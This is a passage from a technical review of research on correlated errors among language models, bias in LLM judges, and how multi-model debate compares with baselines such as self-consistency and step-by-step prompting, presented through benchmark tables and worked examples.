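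Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a larger collection of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, and measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. They then estimated how this rate depends on the models' accuracy and who made them.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
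| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if models chose wrong options at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Added by a shared developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Added by a shared base architecture | not available | 7.6 points |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

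The overlapping pair in the previous section also gave the same answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, so that example was realistic in this respect. But the HELM figure does not measure how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters just as much for the reliability of an agreed answer.

On HELM, two models' accuracy is a much better predictor of matching errors than whether they share a developer. By the estimates in the table, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

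Similar outputs alone do not show why models agree. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two models may agree because each reasoned to the answer independently, because both saw the test questions in training, or because their training pipelines gave them the same habits.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This extends the finding beyond exams, but the evidence is weaker because suitability for a job is partly a matter of opinion, and any quirk in the human ratings looks like an error that all the models share.

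### Similarity rises with capability

Goel and colleagues, using CAPA, also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. They divided 130 openly available models into five bands by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its band that came from different developers. The pattern held on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The study compared weaker and stronger models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, but did not follow one group of developers over time or include closed commercial models.

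Question difficulty does not seem to explain most of the trend. Strong models might miss only the hardest questions, where a tempting wrong option is more likely, but Goel and colleagues found that similarity was nearly constant across difficulty levels, rising only slightly on the hardest questions. Faulty answer keys could also contribute. As models improve, questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", and good models should agree on those questions. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues separate this effect from real shared mistakes.

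Training models to follow instructions may be another cause. Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers, had a CAPA of 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after it. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar data for this stage. A version of Falcon3 with a different internal design (Mamba) had a CAPA of 0.07 with the same instruction-trained Llama model. The design may therefore matter too, but a few comparisons between small models are not enough evidence to be sure.

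### Why a judge from another company can still be biased

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. Because models tend to favour their own writing, a common precaution is to choose a judge other than the model being tested. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough, using nine judges and 39 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and other families. Each model answered 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, once with the options shown and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

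Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects quality, because good models resemble good judges and also deserve higher marks. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was lower but still significant for every judge, which they call affinity bias. It ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B.

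For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. This example probably overstates the bias, since the Qwen2.5 models did unusually well on free-text answers compared with their multiple-choice scores. The same mismatch could affect the statistical control, which also relies on multiple-choice accuracy.

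Shared mistakes are enough to produce this bias, even if the judge has no preference for a familiar style. Suppose a judge marks a model's answers by comparing them with its own, which are right on 90 of 100 questions. The model is right on 60 questions, including 2 that the judge gets wrong. The model also gets the judge's other 8 errors wrong, with the same wrong answer on 5 of them. The judge credits the model with the 58 answers they both get right plus the 5 shared mistakes, so the model scores 63 instead of 60. A perfect model would score 90 instead of 100. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for the others. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

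Choosing a judge from another company removes only the part of this error that comes from a shared developer. On HELM, the average pair of models made matching errors at a rate 27 points above random choice, and a shared developer added 2.2 points. A strong judge from another company may resemble a strong model more closely than a weak judge from the model's own company does. The choice of judge should therefore depend on the measured overlap between its errors and the model's, or on how well its marks agree with known answers.

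Coming from the same company can still add a separate bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four older open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare pairs of answers to 194 open-ended prompts. Testing whether a judge supports its own family more than the others can confuse bias with answer quality. Qwen had a gap of 16.0 points on this test and Yi had a gap of −0.4, but the whole panel also rated Qwen's answers the best and Yi's the worst.

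Awuni and colleagues compared the scores that different judges gave to answers from the same model family. With a win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, Qwen's answers averaged 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other three judges. Yi's averaged 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. Both families scored 7.6 points higher with a judge from their own family. The average gain across all four families was 6.7 points, and controlling for human judgements of quality did not reduce the effect.

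Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Each piece of text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as text from other families. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%, though this does not prove that familiarity causes the preference. If it does, a judge from another company would still favour any model whose writing is predictable to it. The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

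### Can differences in writing predict shared failure?

A developer needs questions with known answers to measure directly how often models make the same mistake. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou looked for a substitute that needs only samples of ordinary writing. Their study covers all 703 pairs among 38 models, including GPT-5.6. Each model wrote 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts.

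The researchers compared these texts with a file-compression program, which shortens text by reusing patterns. If two responses take up much less space together than separately, they share many patterns. Some of that similarity comes only from how often each character appears. To remove this effect, they also compressed scrambled copies of the responses and subtracted the part of the measured distance between responses that the scrambled copies predicted. The remaining distance reflects the order of the characters. Tieman and Markou interpret it as a sign of how differently two models generate text, though it does not show what happens inside them.

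They then measured shared failure on ten separate benchmarks, with each model answering every question five times. Among the pairs of answers with at least one error, they calculated the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. For the overlapping pair in the previous section, this share is 7.2 / 28 = 26%.

Unlike CAPA, their correction for chance accounts for wrong options that models in general tend to choose. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If the overlapping pair's errors were independent, both models would be wrong in 11.1% (0.04 / 0.36) of the cases where at least one was wrong. If the models were equally likely to choose any of three wrong options, a third of those double errors would match, so the expected rate would be 3.7%. If the other models' wrong answers match 60% of the time, the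 expected rate rises to 6.7%. The corrected score, which again divides the excess by the largest possible excess, then falls from 0.23 to 0.20.

The correction still assumes that independent models fail on unrelated questions, so it does not remove the effect of shared difficulty. Two models whose errors overlap only because the same third of the questions is hard for both, as in an earlier example, would also score 0.20 if their wrong answers matched 60% of the time. The score is therefore more useful for comparing pairs on the same benchmark than for deciding whether a given pair is independent.

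Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer failures. The average corrected score fell from 0.167 in the least diverse group of pairs to 0.086 in the most diverse. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the correlation between diversity and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four of them individually. Similarity of meaning had little relation to shared failure, since the pairs most and least similar in meaning scored 0.141 and 0.139, respectively.

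A correlation of −0.216 is weak and accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in how the pairs rank. The result also depends on the adjustment based on scrambled copies. Without it, greater compression distance went with slightly more shared failure. The measure could help a developer shortlist models to combine, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel chosen this way gives better answers.

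### Questions that every model gets wrong

Even a perfect measure of pairwise overlap does not fully describe how mistakes overlap in a panel of more than two models. In the two panels below, each of the models A, B and C misses two of four questions, and any two of them share exactly one miss.

| Question | Models that are wrong in panel 1 | Models that are wrong in panel 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
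| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | none |

All the pairwise figures are identical, but panel 1 has a question that no model answers correctly and panel 2 has none. Chen (2026) stresses this difference in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, because voting and any other method that picks one of the models' answers must fail on a question that every model gets wrong.

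Chen's measurements from June 2026 cover 67 models from 21 providers, from small open models up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, every model failed on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a rate of only about 2%. With only 17 such questions, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Two or three of these models would all be wrong more often than all 67 would, since fewer models have a chance to be right.

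The best single model solved 83.6% of the problems, but 94.8% were solved by at least one of the 67 models. A peer could therefore still have helped the best model on the 11.2% of problems that it missed and another model solved.

Chen also compared errors within and across model families in a smaller pool of 15 models. On a mix of older benchmarks, the average correlation between errors was 0.528 within a family and 0.459 across families. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.402 and 0.380. As in the 2025 studies, using models from different companies reduced the overlap, but most of it remained.

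The measured rate of shared failure can depend heavily on the test format. Each of 79 GPQA science questions was answered correctly by at least one model when the answer options were visible. When Chen removed the options and asked for free-text answers, every model failed on 10 of the 79 (12.7%). Multiple choice hides shared failures because some model will usually pick the right option by luck. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that none of them was right would be less than one in a million. A panel of five language models graded the free-text answers, so the 12.7% could include some errors that the graders shared.

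*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and stayed about the same after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, forecasting errors can be highly correlated without shared bias. If two forecasters both give an event a 30% chance, and 30% is the best possible estimate, their errors will be identical whether or not the event happens.

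### Overlap before and after discussion

In all these studies, the models answered or wrote separately, so the results show how often a second model could supply a right answer that the first one lacks, but not what happens once the first model reads it. Suppose the two 80% accurate models from the previous section discuss each question and always settle on one of their first answers. With overlapping errors, both are right at first on 72% of the questions and exactly one is right on another 16%. Their joint accuracy is 88% if the right model always persuades the other, and 72% if the wrong model always does.

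For the pair with independent errors, the possible range is wider, from 64% to 96%. A less similar peer gives a model more chances to correct its wrong answers but also more chances to abandon its right ones, and benchmark overlap cannot predict which will happen more often. Goel and colleagues report that a model gained more from training on another model's labels when the two were less alike, but training on labels differs from reading a peer's argument and deciding whether to accept it.

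## Benchmark comparisons of mixed-model debate with simpler methods

Whether debate between different models looks worthwhile depends on the alternative. Suppose model A answers 75% of a set of questions correctly and model B answers 65%. Both are right on 55% of the questions, only A on 20%, only B on 10%, and neither on 15%. If the two models debate, keep every right answer they share and never solve a question that both got wrong, then

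accuracy = 55% + 30% × *s*,

where *s* is how often the right answer prevails on the 30% of questions that exactly one model got right. At *s* = 1/2 the debate scores 70%, the average of its two members. It needs *s* = 2/3 to match A, which a user could simply have asked alone. At *s* = 1 it scores 85%.

A debate between different models can outperform its average member and still do worse than its best one. The average member is the relevant baseline for someone who can't tell which model is best, and the best member for someone who can. A third baseline matches the debate's compute by giving a simpler method, such as self-consistency, the same number of model calls.

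### Same-model debate against one careful answer

Much of the case against debate rests on a broad comparison by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Two of the methods were Du and colleagues' procedure and Liang and colleagues' Multi-Persona, in which a judge decides between two opposing debaters. The other three (Exchange-of-Thought, ChatEval and AgentVerse) give the agents different roles. All the agents in a debate ran on the same model, and each debate took about six calls per question.

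The main baseline was step-by-step prompting, which uses a single call with the added instruction "Let's think step by step". Zhang and colleagues ran each of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark three times and tested the differences for statistical significance. No debate method beat step-by-step prompting in more than 20% of the combinations. Four of the methods beat it in roughly 15%, and Multi-Persona showed no significant improvement.

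Self-consistency did better still. The averages below are for GPT-4o-mini on the seven benchmarks outside programming, where a vote over answers is possible.

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 74.0% |
| Step-by-step prompting | 79.0% |
| Self-consistency | 80.4% |
| Debate as in Du and colleagues | 77.7% |
| Multi-Persona | 71.3% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 75.4% |
| ChatEval | 78.2% |
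| AgentVerse | 76.7% |

Self-consistency had the highest score on five of the seven benchmarks. ChatEval beat it on AGIEval, a collection of human entrance and qualification exams. Two debate methods beat it by one to two points on MATH, a set of competition problems. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, AgentVerse scored 85.6% and step-by-step prompting scored 78.1%.

The choice of baseline also helps explain why earlier papers were more positive. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a direct answer in 34 of 45 combinations of method and benchmark. But telling the model to think step by step was enough to raise its MMLU score from 65.3% to 80.7% without debate.

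### How copies reinforce a shared habit

Choi and colleagues' counting model predicts that debate between identical agents leaves their average accuracy unchanged. *When Debate Fails*, a 2025 workshop paper by Oh, Jeong and colleagues, argues instead that debate among copies of a model amplifies its biases, because every copy reasons in the same way.

The full version, *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), measures this with Fibonacci Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing objects from a pile and neither may take more than twice as many as the opponent just took. The best move can be calculated, so the researchers could distinguish popular moves from correct ones. They sampled 20 responses to estimate how often a model chose each move, then ran three rounds of debate. Every move that the model had chosen more than half the time became more frequent,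 whether it was right or wrong.

Oh and colleagues describe the change with a formula for two agents. Let *p*₀ be the probability of a move before the debate and *p* its current probability. If both agents choose the move, it survives. If only one does, it wins with probability *p*₀, so that its original popularity settles the argument:

new *p* = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *p*₀.

Over three rounds, a move that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 69% and then 74%, while a correct move that starts at 40% falls to 26%. The formula does not include the quality of the reasons, yet its predictions differed from the measurements by only 2.5% on average. However, this fit comes from a single game, and a good argument may be easier to recognise in other tasks.

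The proposed remedy still uses copies of a single model, but the model first works out the game's strategy and then writes a different prompt for each copy. This raised the win rate by 19% compared with ordinary debate. Some of the improvement probably came from the strategy step rather than the variety of prompts. Even without debate, the new prompts increased GPT-4o-mini's average share of best moves across four games from 40% to 57%.

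### Mixing two models

Zhang and colleagues tested Heter-MAD, which randomly selects GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B for each agent response and leaves the rest of the debate method unchanged. For every method, accuracy was 2.7% to 8.2% higher than the average of the two single-model debates. These gains are relative, so an 8.2% gain on a base of 70% is 5.7 percentage points.

That average is a lenient baseline, because a user could run the debate with only the better model. With Du and colleagues' method, mixed debate averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for the better single-model debate. On MATH, however, mixed debate scored 71.1%, below the single-model debate's 75.4%. GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step prompting averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks, using one call per question instead of six.

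Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions by whether both models, one model or neither could solve them. The gain came from the questions that only one model could solve, the only group in which mixing gives a model a right answer it lacks. The same reasoning could explain the loss on MATH. If one model produces most of the right answers to these questions, giving half of its turns to the other removes more right answers than it adds.

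Mixed debate had its most favourable result when Zhang and colleagues added step-by-step prompts, beating self-consistency on six of seven benchmarks. But self-consistency takes all its samples from one model, so this comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the exchange of arguments or from pooling two models' answers. Comparing mixed debate with a vote over independent step-by-step answers from both models would distinguish these explanations.

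### What a different model has to add

A different model can disagree for an unhelpful reason, which is that one or both models are guessing. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, separate this kind of disagreement from a real difference of view. They sample each agent several times on the same question and use the identity

total uncertainty = disagreement between agents + average instability within agents.

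Total uncertainty is the entropy of the agents' pooled answers, which measures how spread out those answers are. The first term on the right is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the agents' answer distributions differ, and the second is the average entropy of each agent's own answers. If one agent always answers 3 and the other always answers 4, the pooled answers split evenly and all the uncertainty lies between the agents. The split is the same if both agents choose between 3 and 4 by a coin flip, but then all the uncertainty lies within the agents, and their views don't differ.

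In two-agent debates on problems from MATH, disagreement between agents generally shrank from round to round, even in debates that failed. Mixed pairs usually started with more disagreement than same-model pairs, but this improved accuracy only when each agent's own answers stayed stable. In the failed debates with Llama models, the agents' answers did not stay stable.

Qiao and colleagues also present a theorem on the advantage of mixed panels. They assume that a message from a different model carries more new information than a second message from the same model, and conclude that replacing a same-model message with a different-model one increases the total information. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Information here concerns the receiving agent's beliefs, not the right answer, so a persuasive mistake would also count.

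Their most useful evidence compares two debate partners for the small model Qwen2.5-3B. By the fifth round of debate with a copy of itself, its average score on five mathematics tests had risen from 36.9% to 39.8%. With the stronger Qwen3-4B as its partner, its average rose from 38.8% to 54.8%. Its GSM8K score in that pairing rose from 82.8% to 87.3%, while the stronger model stayed at about 90.5%, so a user who wanted the best answer on GSM8K could have asked the stronger model alone. The stronger model's stable score contradicts one prediction of the counting model, that a stronger agent loses accuracy when it reads a weaker agent's answers.

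Qiao and colleagues then trained the two models together. The rewards, which required an answer key, were for right answers and for messages that improved the partner's next answer. The training also gave less weight to answers written with low confidence. The weaker model's average after five rounds rose to 66.5%, compared with 60.2% for joint training without these additions.

### Teams of stronger models and their best member

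The studies discussed so far used small or older models. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four different models, and some teams included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models in each team answered separately, discussed the question freely for four rounds and then voted. Pappu and colleagues also tested the same teams with the debate procedure of Du and colleagues and with a plain vote, using 100 questions per benchmark. The benchmarks included SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

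| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average member | 77.3% | 67.3% | 38.3% | 17.6% | 51.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 83.0% | 73.0% | 44.0% | 14.0% | 61.0% |
| Free discussion | 86.0% | 76.0% | 51.0% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate as in Du and colleagues | 87.0% | 80.0% | 48.0% | 26.0% | 70.0% |
| Best member | 86.5% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 29.0% | 73.5% |
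| At least one member right | 91.8% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 47.5% | 79.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1%, is the relative gap between free discussion and the last row, which a team could match only by identifying the right member on every question. Free discussion scored 0.5 to 10.5 points below the best single model. Debate beat the best member on two benchmarks and lost on three. With only 100 questions, a difference of one or two points is too small to mean much.

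Both forms of exchange beat the plain vote on all five benchmarks. The gap was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 scored 29% alone and the other three models scored between 12.5% and 15%. The weaker models could outvote GPT-5, so the team scored only 14% by voting, compared with 28% after discussion. This is good evidence that exchange between different models can do more than pool their answers. However, the comparison didn't control for compute, since each model wrote several times in the discussions but only once in the vote.

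Pappu and colleagues also told teams which member was the expert on each question. Teams then beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks, reaching 36% on Humanity's Last Exam. But the experimenters needed the answer key to identify the expert.

To find out why teams lose expertise, researchers gave older models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini) an exercise from organisational psychology. The team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and its error is the total distance between its ranking and NASA's. When only one of the four agents had the expert information, the team's error was 25.1, compared with 15.0 for that agent alone. Naming the expert did not help (25.4). Discussion did little harm when all four agents had the information (16.2).

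The transcripts suggest that the teams lost accuracy by compromising. Agents without the information often proposed a position between the expert's and their own, and the gap was larger in teams that did this more (a correlation of 0.55). The gap also grew with team size. This explanation may apply less to the benchmarks, since most exam questions, unlike rankings, don't allow a middle position.

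### Separating the peers from the second look

An agent in a debate reads its peers' answers and also gets another chance to work on the problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna separated these effects in *The Cost of Consensus* (May 2026). They ran panels of ten copies of a small model for three rounds, followed by a vote. In one control, the copies revised their answers without seeing any peers. In another, they read reasoning about unrelated problems. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger and less familiar numbers, and MMLU-Hard consists of questions from five difficult MMLU subjects.

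| Model and test | One answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Separate self-correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
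| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored below separate self-correction in all six rows, although it always used more than twice as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and up to 3.4 times as many. The gap between debate and the better control was statistically significant for Qwen and Ministral but not for Llama. Most of Qwen's large improvement on GSM-Hard cannot have come from its peers, since it also appeared in both controls. The prompt limited the first answer to four lines, so the later rounds may have helped partly by giving the model more space for calculation.

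Self-correction did not always score higher than debate. When Bertalanič and Fortuna used a setting that makes Qwen's answers more varied, its self-correction score on MMLU-Hard dropped from 66.7% to 60.0%, slightly below debate at 61.7%. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode also scored higher with debate on MMLU-Hard (90%, versus 87% with self-correction), but not on GSM-Hard.

They also tried two mixed panels, each with five copies of two models.

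| Panel and test | Mixed debate | Mixed, separate self-correction | Best single-model debate | Best single-model self-correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen and Llama, GSM-Hard | 33.7% | 35.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen and Llama, MMLU-Hard | 48.3% | 51.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama and Ministral, GSM-Hard | 62.0% | 50.0% | 39.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama and Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 48.0% | 54.5% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

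The mixed panel did worse than a panel made up only of the better model in six of eight comparisons, though only four of the eight involved debate. On GSM-Hard, the mixed panel of Qwen and Llama scored 25.1 points lower with debate and 26.0 points lower when its members never read each other's answers, so debate did not cause the loss.

Mixing is also an unlikely cause. Before any exchange, at least one of the ten agents in that panel was right on only 19.3% of the questions. In the main experiment, a single Qwen agent was right on 25.6%, so a panel with five of them should have exceeded 19.3%. The mixed run probably had harder questions or different settings, so the 25.1 points are weak evidence against mixed debate. The losses on MMLU-Hard don't have this problem.

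The panel of Llama and Ministral is the exception. On GSM-Hard its debate scored 62.0%, which is 22.7 points above the better single-model debate. Part of that margin comes from a weak baseline, since debate among copies of Ministral had made that model much less accurate. The gain over Ministral's separate self-correction is 13.7 points. At least one agent was right at the start on only 54% of the questions, so the debate must have produced some right answers that no agent had at first. All the mixed-model results come from one run of 100 questions per test, and Bertalanič and Fortuna call them preliminary.

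### How the verdict changes with the baseline

The table below shows how mixed debate did against each baseline in three of the studies above.

| Mixed debate compared with | Zhang and colleagues (two models) | Pappu and colleagues (four models, free discussion) | Bertalanič and Fortuna (two small models) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average member | Better with every debate method | Better on 5 of 5 tests | Better in 1 of 4 debates |
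| Best member | Better on average than the better single-model debate, but worse on MATH | Worse on 5 of 5 tests | Better in 1 of 4 debates |
| Equal compute, or the closest test of it | Better than self-consistency on 6 of 7 tests, with step-by-step prompts | Better than a vote on 5 of 5 tests, but with more compute | Better than separate self-correction in 1 of 4 debates, with more compute |

The meaning of "member" varies by column. Pappu and colleagues compare the team with one model answering alone, while the other two studies compare a mixed panel with a panel of copies of one model. Zhang and colleagues' mixed debate without step-by-step prompts scores slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini answering once, step by step.

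The result also depends on how accurate the panel's members are. Pappu and colleagues chose teams whose members differed widely in accuracy, which makes it easy to beat the average member but hard to match the best one. In the example with models A and B, the right answer had to prevail on two thirds of the middle group for the debate to match A. If A and B were equally accurate, the debate would beat both of them whenever the right answer prevailed on more than half of that group. Mixed debate is therefore most likely to help when the models are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Such pairs may be hard to find among the strongest models, since Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as their accuracy rises.

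## Experiments that swap one debater for a different model

Replacing a same-model panel with a mixed one changes several things at once, including the panel's average accuracy, its best member and the variety of its answers. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (November 2026), Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues kept two debaters fixed and replaced only the third to find out whether a different model helps because it is different or because it is better. They used models released in 2024 and 2025.

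### Matched panels

Each comparison has a peer and a receiver, which is the model whose revisions the researchers track. The comparison uses three panels of three debaters:

- three copies of the receiver
- three copies of the peer
- two copies of the receiver and one peer.

Each debate followed the procedure of Du and colleagues, with four rounds of revision. The questions came from GSM8K and from "MATH-hard", the 262 hardest problems in MATH-500.

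Models also change their answers after reading copies of themselves, so the panel with three copies of the receiver is the control. Without it, every correction would seem to be an effect of the different model. GPT-4.1 corrected 26.6% of its wrong answers on MATH-hard after reading only its own copies, and 41.8% when Gemini-2.5-Flash replaced one of the copies.

The main outcome is the net gain, which is the change in the receivers' accuracy in the mixed panel minus the change in the control, both after the first exchange. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, started at 44.2% on MATH-hard. Among its copies, it corrected 3.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.8% of its right ones. Next to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 51.4% and 6.5%. The changes in accuracy were therefore about

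control: 55.8 × 0.030 − 44.2 × 0.088 = −2.2 points

mixed panel: 55.8 × 0.514 − 44.2 × 0.065 = +25.8 points.

The difference is 28.0 points. The reported net gain is 28.2, because the two panels did not start at exactly the same accuracy.

Nilayam and colleagues relate the net gain to two quantities, peer advantage and reception. Peer advantage is how much more accurate the peer is than the receiver on the same questions, measured from the first answers of the two same-model panels. Reception is how often a receiver whose first answer was wrong becomes right after the first exchange, when the peer's first answer was right.

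### Gains with a stronger and a weaker peer

| Receiver | Peer | Test | Peer advantage (points) | Reception | Net gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-7B | MATH-hard | −9.7 | 14.7% | +1.0 |
| Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | GSM8K | −4.8 | 36.9% | +0.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4.1 | MATH-hard | −3.5 | 32.5% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | MATH-hard | +3.5 | 83.3% | +4.8 |
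| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-hard | +4.3 | 83.1% | +4.8 |
| Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | GSM8K | +4.8 | 78.5% | +3.6 |
| Qwen-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-hard | +14.7 | 63.0% | +11.1 |
| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | GSM8K (100 questions) | +23.3 | 17.9% | +5.0 |
| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-hard | +36.0 | 71.0% | +28.2 |

The average net gain was 0.49 points in the three cases where the peer was less accurate than the receiver. In the six cases where the peer was more accurate, every net gain was positive and the average was 9.58 points, or 5.9 without Llama-70B.

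Two pairs of models were tested in both directions, and their results are the clearest evidence against difference as the cause of the gains. GPT-4.1 gained 4.8 points from reading Gemini-2.5-Flash, but Gemini lost 0.1 points from reading GPT-4.1. Llama-8B gained 3.6 points from reading Qwen-7B, while Qwen gained 0.6 from reading Llama. Two models differ by the same amount whichever one reads the other, so difference alone would not explain why only the weaker model in each pair gained much.

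Nilayam and colleagues call positive peer advantage a gate, but they tested no pair with an advantage between −3.5 and +3.5 points, so the results can't show whether gains begin abruptly at zero. The nine cases are also not independent, since the same few models recur and GPT-OSS-120B is the peer in three of the six favourable ones.

### Advantage multiplied by reception

The nine net gains closely follow a simple formula:

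net gain ≈ 0.6 + 1.088 × peer advantage × reception,

where a negative advantage counts as zero. The equation printed in the paper has no constant term, but the predictions that Nilayam and colleagues make with it imply one of about 0.6 points. The formula accounts for nearly all of the variation in the gains (R² = 0.995), compared with 0.776 for a formula based on advantage alone.

That improvement depends almost entirely on Llama-1B. Its peer was 23.3 points more accurate, and advantage alone would predict a gain of about 15 points, but Llama-1B seldom adopted the peer's right answers and gained only 5.0. This run was the smallest, with 100 questions, and its reception figure is based on 56 cases. Without this run, R² is 0.9925 for advantage alone and 0.9951 for the product, so reception adds almost nothing in the other eight runs.

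Part of the fit also follows from the definitions. Suppose a receiver is right on 60% of the questions, and the peer is right on all of those and another 15%. The peer advantage is 15 points, all from questions that only the peer got right. If reception is 60%, the receiver corrects 60% of those answers and gains 9 points, which is advantage times reception. The gain can differ from that product only if the receiver changes other answers too. Reception and gain are also calculated from the same revised answers, so the formula can't be used to forecast a gain until someone has run at least one exchange on questions with known answers.

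### One receiver with several peers

A more informative test is whether reception measured with one peer can predict the gain from another. Nilayam and colleagues tested this on MATH-hard, with runs they had not used to fit the formula. The receiver was Qwen-7B, which initially scored 58.7%.

| Peer of Qwen-7B | Peer advantage (points) | Reception | Net gain after one exchange | Net gain after four |
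| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.1 | 62.2% | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.5 | 60.4% | 16.9 | 21.4 |

With the reception measured for Gemma, the predicted gain from GPT-OSS-120B is

0.6 + 1.088 × 21.5 × 0.622 = 15.1 points,

compared with an observed 16.9. In the opposite direction, the reception measured for GPT-OSS-120B predicts a gain of 6.6 points from Gemma, and the observed gain was 7.9. Both predictions were somewhat low but close. Qwen accepted right answers from the two peers at nearly the same rate, and the stronger peer had more of them to offer.

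This is the best evidence in the paper that the formula does more than restate its own definitions, but it covers only one receiver and two peers. The difference in reception could plausibly be anywhere from −13 to +10 points. The peers differ not only in accuracy but also in how they write and explain their answers.

Qwen-72B, a larger model from the receiver's own family, was also a useful peer. It had an advantage of 7.1 points and a reception of 52.2%. Qwen-7B gained 3.4 points from it, compared with about 4.6 under the formula. The reception intervals for Qwen-72B and Gemma overlap, so the experiment showed no clear benefit from choosing a peer from another family.

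### How a stronger peer changes revisions

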